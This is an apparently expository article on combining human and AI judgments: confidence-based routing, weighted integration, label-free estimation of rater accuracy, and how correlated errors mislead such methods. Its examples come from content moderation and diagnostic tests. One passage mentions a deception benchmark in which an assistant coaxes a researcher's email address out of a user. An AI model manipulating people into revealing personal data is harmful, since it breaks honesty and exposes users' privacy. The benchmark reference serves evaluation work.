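|---|---|---|
| Cases in the test | 1,918 | 952 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on the same cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Cases used to choose the threshold | the test cases | separate cases |

The low-confidence figures for Xu and colleagues cover 122 test questions, chosen from those with the lowest confidence in each source. These aren't exactly the questions that the routers sent to people, but people were slightly less accurate than the AI on them, so the condition for a gain didn't hold.

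The gain of 0.4 points is four questions out of 952. Three came from FACTS Search, a set of web-research questions and the closest match to the task Jain and colleagues used. On the 20 questions in that set with the lowest confidence, people got nine right and the AI got six. The earlier gains of 1.3 to 2.3 points from this study were each on a single benchmark, and in two of the three cases people had help from AI. Xu and colleagues calculated that their test had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an overall effect as small as 0.4 points, so they can't rule out that the true gain is zero.

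The AI was wrong and the human majority right on 8.9% of the questions, but the routers couldn't identify these cases. A perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy overall and 53.3% on the 122 low-confidence questions.

Xu and colleagues' main explanation is that the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. The results in their appendix fit this explanation on the three deception datasets, where confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). But on 191 questions from eight sources, confidence separated them well (AUROC about 0.80).

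A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful routing, because it shows where the AI is likely to be wrong but not whether a person would do better. Some of the 0.80 may reflect differences between hard and easy subjects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the AI was right 19.3% of the time and people 12.5%. Low confidence would have been justified there, but sending those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

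Two of the deception datasets had the opposite problem. People had more to contribute, but the AI's confidence did not indicate where. In one, people noticed when an assistant was coaxing a researcher's email address out of a user, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing such cases by the type of threat instead of by confidence.

Several other differences between the studies favoured Jain and colleagues. Their human raters were 7 points behind the AI overall, compared with 19 points for Xu and colleagues. Their AI rater was trained specifically for one task, and they had more human ratings per case. Both studies used crowd workers, so neither shows what specialists could add on specialist questions.

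Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini are also well behind current models. A stronger model makes fewer errors for people to correct, but the gain from combining the two still depends on how accurate people are, relative to the model, on the cases where it remains unsure.

### Weighting both answers by confidence

Routing ignores the model's answer once a person has been asked, and it usually ignores how sure the person is. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, by Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, keeps all of this information. Each rater's answer becomes a number x, whose sign shows which of two answers the rater chose and whose size is the rater's confidence. For a person H and a model M, the probability of the first answer is

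P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b_H x_H + b_M x_M)).

Logistic regression on labelled cases sets the weights b. Suppose it gives reviewer A a weight of 2 and the classifier a weight of 3, with b₀ = 0 and confidence measured from 0 to 1. The classifier calls a post a violation with confidence 0.4, and A calls it harmless with confidence 0.9. The total is 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, so the probability of a violation is 0.35. If A's confidence were 0.3, the total would be +0.6 and the probability 0.65. A router that sends A every post on which the classifier's confidence is below 0.5 would accept A's answer of harmless in both cases.

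The regression fits all the weights together, so it can give less weight to raters who tend to repeat one another. It therefore depends less on conditional independence than a rule that multiplies separate error rates, but it needs labelled cases to estimate the overlap between raters. It is a simpler version of a method from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), which explicitly models the correlation between human and machine confidence. Yáñez and colleagues estimated that the Bayesian version would take 12 to 13 days on their data, while the regression takes seconds.

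The main test used 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each containing a real abstract and a copy with altered results. Each of 171 neuroscientists judged three pairs, picking the real abstract and rating their confidence. Three Llama 2 language models each picked the version whose wording was more predictable to the model, and the difference in predictability between the two versions served as its confidence. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models.

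When the researchers gave every answer the same confidence, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. On distorted photographs, by contrast, removing confidence made no difference to teams of people and machines, because the image classifiers gave high scores to most of their answers. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose language models that were not far ahead of the experts, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. They expect much better models would benefit less from a human partner.

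The person's own confidence is most useful when the person knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the classifier is 80% confident on a group of similar posts and is right on 80% of them. For half of the posts, A can see earlier messages that make the answer clear, and is right 95% of the time. For the other half, A has no such messages and is right 55% of the time. A router without access to the messages can use only A's average accuracy of 75%, so it keeps the classifier's answers and is right 80% of the time.

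If A judges every post and reports being sure or unsure, a weighted combination can follow A when A is sure and the classifier otherwise, which makes it right on 87.5% of the posts. With only A's label, the combination would always follow the classifier, because a reviewer who is right 75% of the time never outweighs a classifier that is right 80% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that if the person has information the router lacks, the router usually can't match a router that has it.

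The disadvantage of weighting is that a person has to judge every case. Yáñez and colleagues tested it on different data than the two routing studies used, so their results don't show which method is more accurate. Xu and colleagues tried a version of routing that uses the human answer only when people are confident and the AI isn't. This version also requires human answers in advance. It was right on 69.3% of the questions, compared with 69.2% for the simple threshold.

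### Routing without labels

All three studies used true answers to set up their methods. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using 1,918 labelled sentences. Xu and colleagues fitted their calibration and thresholds using 634 labelled questions. Yáñez and colleagues fitted the weights on 99 of their 100 pairs of abstracts, tested them on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair.

An operator without labels has to assume that the model's confidence is calibrated and that people have some particular accuracy on the cases they will receive. The operator can then set the threshold to that accuracy. In the fact-checking study, people's overall accuracy would have been too high a threshold, because people were also less accurate on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The human vote was right on 80.6% of all sentences, but only thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone. With a threshold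 of about 0.81, the operator would have paid for more human ratings without any gain in accuracy.

Some methods try to calibrate the model without labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) collects two answers from the model to each question and checks whether they agree. If the model's original confidence is around 0.9 on a group of questions, but its two answers agree on only 70% of them, the method lowers the confidence to about 0.7. This brought confidence closer to accuracy across five tasks and nine models. But the method's mathematical guarantee covers only how often a model's two answers agree, so a model that repeats the same mistake will still appear confident.

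Other methods use a second model to calibrate the first. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) requires a reference model that is already roughly calibrated, and suggests using a few labels to choose one if the operator has no other way to choose. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the language model as it was before its later training, as do the methods described earlier for correcting overconfidence. It beat other label-free methods in 29 of 30 comparisons, but did worse than temperature scaling fitted with labels on three of the five datasets.

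Even with a perfectly calibrated model, a router would still need an estimate of how accurate people are where the model is unsure. The operator would have to assume a figure or buy labels for a small audit sample of those cases.

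## How agreement between raters can reveal their accuracy

A router needs to know how accurate people are. An operator without labels can calculate this from how often raters agree, if three raters judge the same posts and their errors are conditionally independent. Their answers are then correlated only because each depends on the truth, so the strength of the correlations shows how closely each rater follows the truth.

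### Three raters and no labels

Assume that each rater is as accurate on violations as on harmless posts, as A, B and the classifier are. Two raters with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = 4pq − 2p − 2q + 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The term 2p − 1 is a rater's margin over guessing. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect rater. Each agreement rate therefore gives the product of two margins:

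| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of their margins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62% | 0.24 |
| A and the classifier | 74% | 0.48 |
| B and the classifier | 66% | 0.32 |

Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third cancels the other two margins and leaves the square of A's margin, 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36. A's margin is therefore 0.6, so A is right 80% of the time. The same steps give squared margins of 0.24 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.16 for B and 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 for the classifier, so their accuracies are 70% and 90%. The share of violations can then be calculated from any rater's flag rate. A flags 80% of violations, 20% of harmless posts and 32% of all posts, so 20% of all posts must break the rule.

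These estimates are sensitive to chance. If A and B agreed on 60% of a sample instead of 62%, the three accuracies would come out at 77%, 68% and 94%. With 1,000 posts, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 1.5 points, so a 2-point error is ordinary. Estimating the accuracy of weak raters requires far more data. If three raters are each right 55% of the time, each pair agrees on 50.5% of posts, and a sample of 1,000 is too small to distinguish that from 50%.

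The formula also assumes symmetric errors, meaning that each rater is as accurate on violations as on harmless posts. Suppose instead that A and B are both lenient. A catches 60% of violations and clears 85% of harmless posts, while B catches 40% and clears 77.5%. They are still right on 80% and 70% of posts, and their errors are still conditionally independent. But they now agree on 65% of posts, and the formula gives accuracies of 84% for A, 72% for B and 86% for the classifier. The operator could notice the problem because, with these accuracies, the three flag rates would imply violation shares of 11%, −4% and 16%, which should be equal and can't be negative.

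### Counting the unknowns

Without the symmetry assumption, each rater has a separate sensitivity and specificity. A model generally needs one independent observed quantity for each unknown, so Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, count both. With R raters, there are 2R + 1 unknowns, made up of 2R error rates and the share of positives. The raters can produce 2^R combinations of answers, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so 2^R − 1 of those frequencies are free to vary.

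| Raters | Unknowns | Observed quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With only A and the classifier, the operator would see that A flags 32% of posts, the classifier flags 26% and both flag 16%. If the classifier is never wrong, 26% of posts are violations, and A catches 62% of them and wrongly flags 22% of the rest. If A is never wrong, 32% of posts are violations, and the classifier catches half of them. Both explanations fit the three figures exactly, as does the true one, so more posts of the same kind would not show which is correct.

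With three raters, there are as many independent observed rates as unknowns. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for this case that don't assume symmetric errors or require an iterative algorithm. The formulas start from the covariance of each pair of raters, which is the rate at which both flag a post minus the rate expected if their answers were unrelated. For A and B, this is 0.16 − 0.32 × 0.38 = 0.0384. It is 0.0768 for A and the classifier, and 0.0512 for B and the classifier.

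Combining them as before gives C = 0.0384 × 0.0768 / 0.0512 = 0.0576 for A. If A's flag rate is f and the share of violations is ρ, then

sensitivity = f + √C × √((1 − ρ)/ρ),

false-alarm rate = f − √C × √(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.2, these are 0.32 + 0.24 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.32 − 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.2, as they should be.

The share ρ comes from the rate at which all three raters flag the same post. Pepe and Janes adjust this rate for the flag rates and pairwise overlaps, then divide by the square root of the product of the three covariances. The result, V, satisfies

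V = √((1 − ρ)/ρ) − √(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

On the platform, V is 1.5, which means that 20% of posts are violations. Pepe and Janes write that they have no intuitive explanation for why this share depends only on V. V can be read as a measure of how uneven the split is between violations and other posts, since it is zero when half of all posts are violations and grows as violations become rarer.

Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution. If B guessed at random, B's covariances with A and the classifier would both be zero, and the formula for A would divide zero by zero. B's answers would then add no information about A or the classifier.

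### Two raters in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate accuracy with only two raters. Both raters judge cases from two populations that have different shares of positives, and each rater's error rates must be the same in both populations. Each population provides three observed quantities, so there are six in total, as many as there are unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two shares of positives.

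The platform could use ordinary posts, of which 20% are violations, and posts that users have reported, of which perhaps 60% are:

| | A flags | Classifier flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| Reported posts | 56% | 58% | 44% |

A's flag rate is 24 points higher on reported posts, and the classifier's is 32 points higher. The same increase in violations caused both changes, so the gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate must be three quarters as large for A as for the classifier. The rates at which both flag the same post then determine the actual values, which are a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% for A, and 90% and 10% for the classifier.

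Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their data came from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium, with estimated infection rates of 2.7% and 71.7%. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

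The match is close, but it is a check only on missed infections, not on false alarms. The populations were also so extreme that a much cruder method, treating the Mantoux test as infallible, gave almost the same error rates for the Tine test.

Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method works less well when the populations are similar. If 25% of reported posts were violations instead of 60%, one flag rate would differ between the populations by only three percentage points and the other by only four. With 1,000 posts from each population, the standard error of such a difference is about two points.

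The assumption that error rates are the same in both populations is harder to defend. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population. Here, people probably report harmless posts because they resemble violations. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless reported posts and 10% of harmless ordinary ones. The calculation would put its false-alarm rate at 6%, lower than the true rate in either population, and A's sensitivity at 70% instead of 80%. These estimates still reproduce all six observed rates exactly, so the operator cannot detect the errors from those rates.

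*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, on testing cattle for tuberculosis, warns that wrongly assuming equal error rates biases the estimates in opposite directions in the two groups. In this example, the false-alarm rate is too low for both. Veterinary researchers still use the design. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* applied it to two tests on four groups of slaughtered cattle and buffaloes.

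### Two AI raters and 400 human labels

An operator with two raters and only one population can use labels to supply the missing information. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two language models classify 35,278 comments in which programmers mention using AI. To classify the kind of task the AI had helped with, the models chose from six task types and a seventh category for false positives, such as a comment by a person named Claude. They agreed on 67% of the comments.

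They combined the models' answers with Dawid–Skene, although with two raters and seven labels the method must estimate 90 unknowns from only 48 observed quantities. To compensate, they set the algorithm's starting values from 400 comments labelled by people, and used priors that favour accurate raters. On another 100 labelled comments, the combined answers agreed with the human ones at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and chance agreement counts for little. On a second question, about how the AI had contributed, they agreed at 0.81. The two human coders, before discussing their disagreements, had agreed with each other at 0.76 on the first question and 0.66 on the second.

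These results are respectable, but the repair gets less from the 400 labelled comments than it could, because it uses them only to set starting values. Starting values affect which solution the algorithm reaches, but not which solutions fit the data best. Keeping the 400 comments in every round with their known labels would add more information. Some categories were also very small. Only 16 of the 500 hand-labelled comments concerned documentation, so the models' error rates on that category are based on about 13 examples.

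The human coders had also removed false positives from their sample, so neither the starting values nor the test covered the false-positive label, which the procedure then gave to 7,697 comments. Among comments with a clear task, the share about improving existing code rose from 5% in the human sample to 16% in the full set. Al Mujahid and colleagues interpret this as evidence of how developers use AI. Since the human sample was random, systematic errors in the combined labels seem a more likely explanation.

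### Every solution has a mirror image

The square of A's margin was 0.36, so the margin could be 0.6 or −0.6. The calculation above used 0.6, but −0.6 fits equally well and gives a mirror-image solution in which every rater is usually wrong. The EM algorithm can reach this solution from a bad starting point.

Because the true class is unobserved, the data don't show which hidden group of posts is "violation" and which is "harmless". Swapping the names turns every rater's hits into false alarms but doesn't change how often each combination of answers occurs. With K classes there are K! ways to assign the names, or 5,040 for seven classes, and more data can't rule any of them out.

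Determining whether the raters are better or worse than chance requires an assumption. Hui and Walter suggest requiring the established test to be better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, assume only that most raters beat chance. If all three covariances are positive, the three raters must be on the same side of chance, so the operator needs to assume only that one of them beats it.

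This is usually a safe assumption for a whole platform, but less so for a narrow group of posts. For example, each of the three raters might misjudge most satirical posts that quote insults to mock them. If A, B and the classifier were right on 20%, 30% and 10% of these posts, with independent errors, an operator who analysed only these posts would again calculate 80%, 70% and 90%.

### Why a perfect fit is no evidence

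With three raters, the model has seven unknowns and seven observed quantities to fit. If the solution contains only possible values (no negative rates, for example), the model reproduces the data exactly, whether or not the raters' errors are conditionally independent. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the model. Pepe and Janes emphasise that data from three tests cannot show whether the independence assumption holds.

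Their example uses three hearing tests on 666 people whose true hearing status was known from a reliable reference. They first estimated everything from the three tests alone, then compared the results with the truth:

| | Estimated from the tests alone | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1: sensitivity / specificity | 84% / 87% | 66% / 60% |
| Test 2: sensitivity / specificity | 76% / 87% | 63% / 64% |
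| Test 3: sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 69% | 75% / 46% |

The fitted model implies that 207 people would test positive on all three tests, and exactly 207 did. But it gives each of them a 99% probability of impaired hearing, when only 63% had it. Among people who tested negative three times, the model puts the probability below 1%, and the true share was 23%. The tests' errors overlapped, and the model took the extra agreement for accuracy. (Lewis and Torgerson also cite this example, but have the 42% and 54% the wrong way round.)

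Researchers with three tests therefore have to defend the assumption that the tests are independent by explaining how they work. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, from Nairobi, argues that its three typhoid tests detect different things. But two of the three detect antibodies, so a patient who has produced few antibodies could get a false negative on both.

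With a fourth rater, the model can fit the data badly, because there are 15 observed quantities and only nine unknowns. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) examined how well the usual checks use this extra information. They simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, in which tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same patients. Each check detected a problem with the model in 65% to 74% of cases.

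The checks correctly flagged tests 1 and 2 as the problem in only 10% to 12% of cases, and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, in 50% to 65%. The model usually fitted the strong agreement between tests 1 and 2 by overestimating their sensitivity, and its estimates then no longer fitted the agreement between tests 3 and 4. An operator who followed the checks would often correct the wrong pair.

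### Ranking many raters at once

With dozens of raters, an operator could apply the three-rater formula to every possible trio, but sampling error would make the answers conflict. Parisi and colleagues use all the pairs together. They code a flag as +1 and a clearance as −1, and show that if errors are conditionally independent, the covariance of raters i and j is

q_ij = (1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1).

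Here π is a rater's *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and b is the share of positives minus the share of negatives. Each covariance is therefore the product of one number for each of the two raters and a constant shared by all pairs. A table of such products has rank one. The covariance is 0.154 for A and B, 0.307 for A and the classifier, and 0.205 for B and the classifier, so the numbers for A, B and the classifier are in the ratio 6 : 4 : 8.

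The diagonal of the table doesn't follow this pattern, because it contains each rater's variance, which depends only on how often that rater flags posts. Parisi and colleagues replace the diagonal with values that fit the pattern. They then compute the table's leading eigenvector, the list of numbers whose products best reproduce the table, and sort the raters by their numbers in that list.

This ranks the raters by accuracy but doesn't determine how accurate each one is. The platform's covariances would be the same if half of all posts were violations and the balanced accuracies were 74%, 66% and 82%. As with V, we need three-way overlaps to determine the share of violations and the accuracies.

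The eigenvector also supplies weights for a vote, which Parisi and colleagues call the *spectral meta-learner*. On the platform, the two reviewers' combined weight of 10 exceeds the classifier's 8, so the weighted vote gives the same result as a majority vote. The weights approximate the optimal log-odds weights well only for raters whose accuracy is near chance. A rater who is right 99% of the time gets 1.6 times A's weight, but the optimal ratio is 3.3. Parisi and colleagues note that the method may therefore do poorly when one rater is much better than the rest.

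In simulations, groups of 100 raters with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80% judged 600 cases. The ranking placed the best rater first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%. The weighted vote was also significantly more accurate than a majority vote.

In some simulations, a third of the raters formed a "cartel" that aimed at a different set of answers. The cartel adds a second pattern to the covariance table, giving it rank two. If the cartel's answers are unrelated to the truth and the honest raters' pattern is stronger, the leading eigenvector gives the cartel no weight once there is enough data. If the cartel's pattern is stronger, the eigenvector reflects that pattern instead.

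Parisi and colleagues also applied the method to 33 machine-learning programs on 17 real datasets. Where errors were roughly independent, it made little difference whether the EM algorithm started from the weighted vote or from a majority vote. On some of the financial data, where many programs were close to guessing, starting from the weighted vote avoided the poor solutions that EM reached from a majority vote. The weighted vote was at least as good a starting point as the majority vote on every dataset, including those where many programs made identical errors.

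### Combining AI verifiers without labels

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to *verifiers*, AI models that score other models' answers. A model answers the same question 50 or 100 times, several verifiers score each response, and the system has to pick a correct response. Each response is a case, each verifier is a rater, and the target is whether the response is correct.

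An extension of the spectral method, published by Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger in 2015, uses three-way overlaps to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues found that it did worse than simply averaging the verifiers' scores in seven of ten settings, because the verifiers' errors were not independent. FUSE therefore adds a check that needs no labels. If errors are independent, the three-way covariance of verifiers i, j and k, divided by the covariance of i and j, equals −2b(2π_k − 1). That depends only on k, so for a given k every pair i and j should give the same result. Large differences between pairs prove that the assumption is wrong. (With three verifiers there is only one pair for each k, and nothing to compare.)

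FUSE then works in three steps for each question:

1. It turns every verifier's score into a yes or no, choosing the cut-offs that make these differences as small as possible.
2. It estimates each verifier's sensitivity and specificity from the two-way and three-way covariances.
3. It calculates the probability that each response is correct from every trio of verifiers and averages the results. It fits a logistic regression on the original scores to these averages, in place of true labels, and picks the response that the regression rates highest.

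The third step requires independence only within trios, not among all the verifiers together.

The table shows how often each method picked a correct response, in per cent. The last two methods had true labels for 5% of the questions.

| Questions and answering model | Random choice | Average score | FUSE | Weaver | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond), Llama 70B | 42.3 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
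| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond), Llama 8B | 28.3 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH500), Llama 8B | 49.9 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| Olympiad problems (IMO Shortlist), Qwen3 30B | 53.3 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 60.2 |

With the two Llama models, FUSE did better than the average score in all ten settings. It did better than Weaver, an earlier method designed for verifiers, in five settings and worse in the other five. So FUSE can replace a small number of labels, though methods with more labels might well do better.

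The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was small, about 14 more correct answers on 649 questions than a random choice gave. On the olympiad problems, FUSE only matched the average. The verifiers there were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, which is when equal weights work best. FUSE also takes a lot of computation, because every verifier has to score every response.

The check on independence can detect shared errors but can't rule them out. If every verifier rewarded confident writing instead of correct reasoning, and their errors were otherwise independent, the pairs would match perfectly. FUSE's accuracy estimate for each verifier would then measure how well that verifier detects confident writing.

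## What happens when raters make the same mistakes

The three-rater formula treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy, so it gives raters higher accuracy estimates when they repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose Reviewer B and the platform's classifier are still right on 70% and 90% of posts, but are now both wrong on 7% of posts instead of 3%. Reviewer A's errors remain independent of theirs.

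| Per 1,000 posts | Independent errors | B and the classifier share errors |
|---|---|---|
| B and the classifier both wrong | 30 | 70 |
| B and the classifier agree | 660 | 740 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 6 | 14 |
| Majority vote right | 902 | 878 |
| Label-free estimate for A (true value 80%) | 80% | 74.5% |
| Label-free estimate for B (true value 70%) | 70% | 74.5% |
| Label-free estimate for the classifier (true value 90%) | 90% | 99% |

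The agreement rate of B and the classifier now implies a product of margins of 0.48 instead of 0.32. A's estimated squared margin is therefore 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.24, which means an accuracy of 74.5%. B's estimated accuracy is also 74.5%. The classifier's estimated squared margin is 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.96, which means an accuracy of 99%. The formula underestimates the accuracy of A, the only rater whose errors are independent, and overestimates that of B and the classifier.

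The majority vote is now worse than the classifier alone. A and B both contradict the classifier on 70 posts and are right on only 24 of them, so letting them overrule it loses a net 22 correct answers. The vote's small advantage disappears with very little dependence, once B and the classifier are both wrong on 33 posts in 1,000 instead of 30.

With the estimated accuracies, A's flag rate implies that 13% of posts are violations, while the other two flag rates imply 26%, which suggests that something is wrong. This mismatch disappears if the operator lets sensitivity and specificity differ. The model then reproduces the frequency of every combination of answers exactly, with 26% violations and a sensitivity of 63% for A. But when B and the classifier flag a post that A clears, the fitted model gives a 98% probability of a violation, far above the correct figure of 37%.

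If all the raters tend to make the same mistakes, the model doesn't lower its accuracy estimate for any of them. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, notes that a general positive correlation among tests makes this kind of model overestimate both sensitivity and specificity.

### Where shared errors come from

Raters can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Suppose a fifth of the posts are hard. The classifier is wrong on half of the hard posts and none of the others, while B is wrong on 70% of the hard posts and 20% of the others. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7% of all posts, as in the table.

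A classifier trained on reviewers' labels can also learn the reviewers' mistakes, such as misreading the insult that is friendly in one community. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists shared training data, similar architectures and reused prompts as further reasons that language models make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) cites large-scale evidence that more capable models make correlated errors even when their architectures differ.

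In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether passages in company accounts met particular accounting rules. The models disagreed on 8,837 items, which human analysts then labelled. On these items, the majority vote had a weighted F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 67.1, and the best single model scored 71.3. So when two models outvoted the best one, they were probably wrong more often than right.

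These items are the hardest ones for a vote, so we can't infer much from the result about the vote's overall accuracy. The other 11,161 items are a bigger concern because all three models agreed on them, and the benchmark uses their shared answer as the label without a human check. Any mistake that all three models share would be among these items and go unnoticed. On the platform, too, an operator who reviewed only disagreements would never find the 14 posts that all three raters get wrong.

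### How much correlation a person and a model can bear

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* gives a formula for the accuracy of a person and a model who both report their confidence. It assumes that each rater privately scores every possible answer, with some noise, and that the two raters' noise has correlation ρ. A rater's ability is the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, divided by the size of the noise. If the person has ability h and the model m, and their noise is equally large, the best combination has ability r, where

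r² = (h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²).

When ρ equals the weaker rater's ability divided by the stronger one's, r equals the stronger rater's own ability and the combination gains nothing. For questions with two answers, each rater's ability follows from their accuracy. The gain over the classifier then disappears at a correlation of 0.66 for reviewer A and 0.41 for reviewer B:

| Correlation | A and the classifier | B and the classifier |
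|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 91.7% |
| 0.2 | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| 0.4 | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| 0.6 | 90.1% | 90.6% |

B's column rises again at the end because the best formula then gives B's score a negative weight. At that point, the score is more useful for detecting the noise B shares with the classifier than for finding the answer. An operator would need a precise estimate of the correlation to exploit this.

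The study measured the correlations on 4,800 distorted photographs, with 145 people and five image networks. For the mildest distortion, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. If B and the classifier were like a typical person and network in that study, B would add nothing, and A would add less than one point.

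The study itself used a harder test, in which a person and a network together had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. They did so only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. The study's predictions used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs and 0.71 for two networks. With those values, the formula implies that adding a person to a 90% accurate model helps more than adding a second such model only if the person is right at least about 82% of the time. If people's and models' scores were uncorrelated, 70% would be enough. The networks predate today's language models, whose correlation with people may be quite different.

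### Workers who paste in a model's answer

People's answers can also resemble a model's because they used a model to produce them. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on one crowdsourcing platform used language models for a summarising task. An operator who combines such workers' answers with a model's may be counting the model's judgment twice.

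Zhang and colleagues compared people with five language models on two kinds of subjective labels. Among items to which a reference model gave the same answer, they measured how far two raters' joint answers departed from what we would expect if their answers were unrelated. This measure is a form of mutual information, not a correlation coefficient, and is zero when the answers are unrelated. In the table, the reference for a pair of models is a separate run of one of them, and the ranges for two people cover all five reference models.

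| Pair of raters | Which chatbot answer is better | Whether a comment is hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.23–0.29 | 0.16–0.19 |
| Two runs of the same model | 0.23–0.26 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Two different models | 0.06–0.20 | 0.00–0.06 |

After accounting for the reference model's answer, two people were therefore more alike than two models. The one exception in the table is GPT-4 paired with itself on the chatbot comparisons, at 0.26 against 0.23 for two people. A person and a model were also less alike than two people when the reference came from the same model. Without a reference, GPT-4's answers on the chatbot comparisons were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

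These figures don't measure shared errors directly, because they don't control for the true answer, and two raters who are both right also look related. The paper says every pair of models exceeded the 0.05 expected from random answers, but on the hatefulness labels 20 of the 25 pairs fell below 0.05. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

The same idea can help find the copied answers. The operator runs a language model on the items, groups them by the model's answer, and scores workers within each group. A worker's score is how often they agree with a colleague on the same item, minus how often their answer matches the colleague's answer to a different item. Suppose that, among posts the model clears, two honest reviewers each flag 20% and agree on 80%. Unrelated answers would match 68% of the time, so each reviewer scores 12 points. A worker who pastes in the model's answer clears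 all of these posts, so they match an honest colleague 80% of the time whether the two answers are to the same post or different ones, and their score is zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some workers with simulated cheats, including some who always gave GPT-4's answer. On the chatbot comparisons, the new score was higher for a randomly chosen real worker than for a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 68% for Dawid–Skene. On three sets of labels for offensive comments, the new score reached 85% to 94% and Dawid–Skene 81% to 89%. However, the operator has to guess which model the workers use, and the method can fail when a worker forms their own opinion first and then blends it with the model's.

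### Modelling the dependence

An operator can instead add the dependence to the model of the raters. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an *Ising model*, which physicists developed for magnets whose neighbouring particles tend to line up. If J_j is 1 when rater j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer y, is

P(J | y) ∝ exp(Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_j<k W_jk J_j J_k).

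Here h_j is rater j's own tendency to vote "yes", which depends on the true answer. W_jk is positive if raters j and k tend to vote "yes" together and negative if they tend not to. When every W_jk is zero, this is the usual model with independent errors.

If the W values are the same for both true answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that allow for the overlap. If the W values differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence, so the best rule has to use pairs of votes as well as individual votes.

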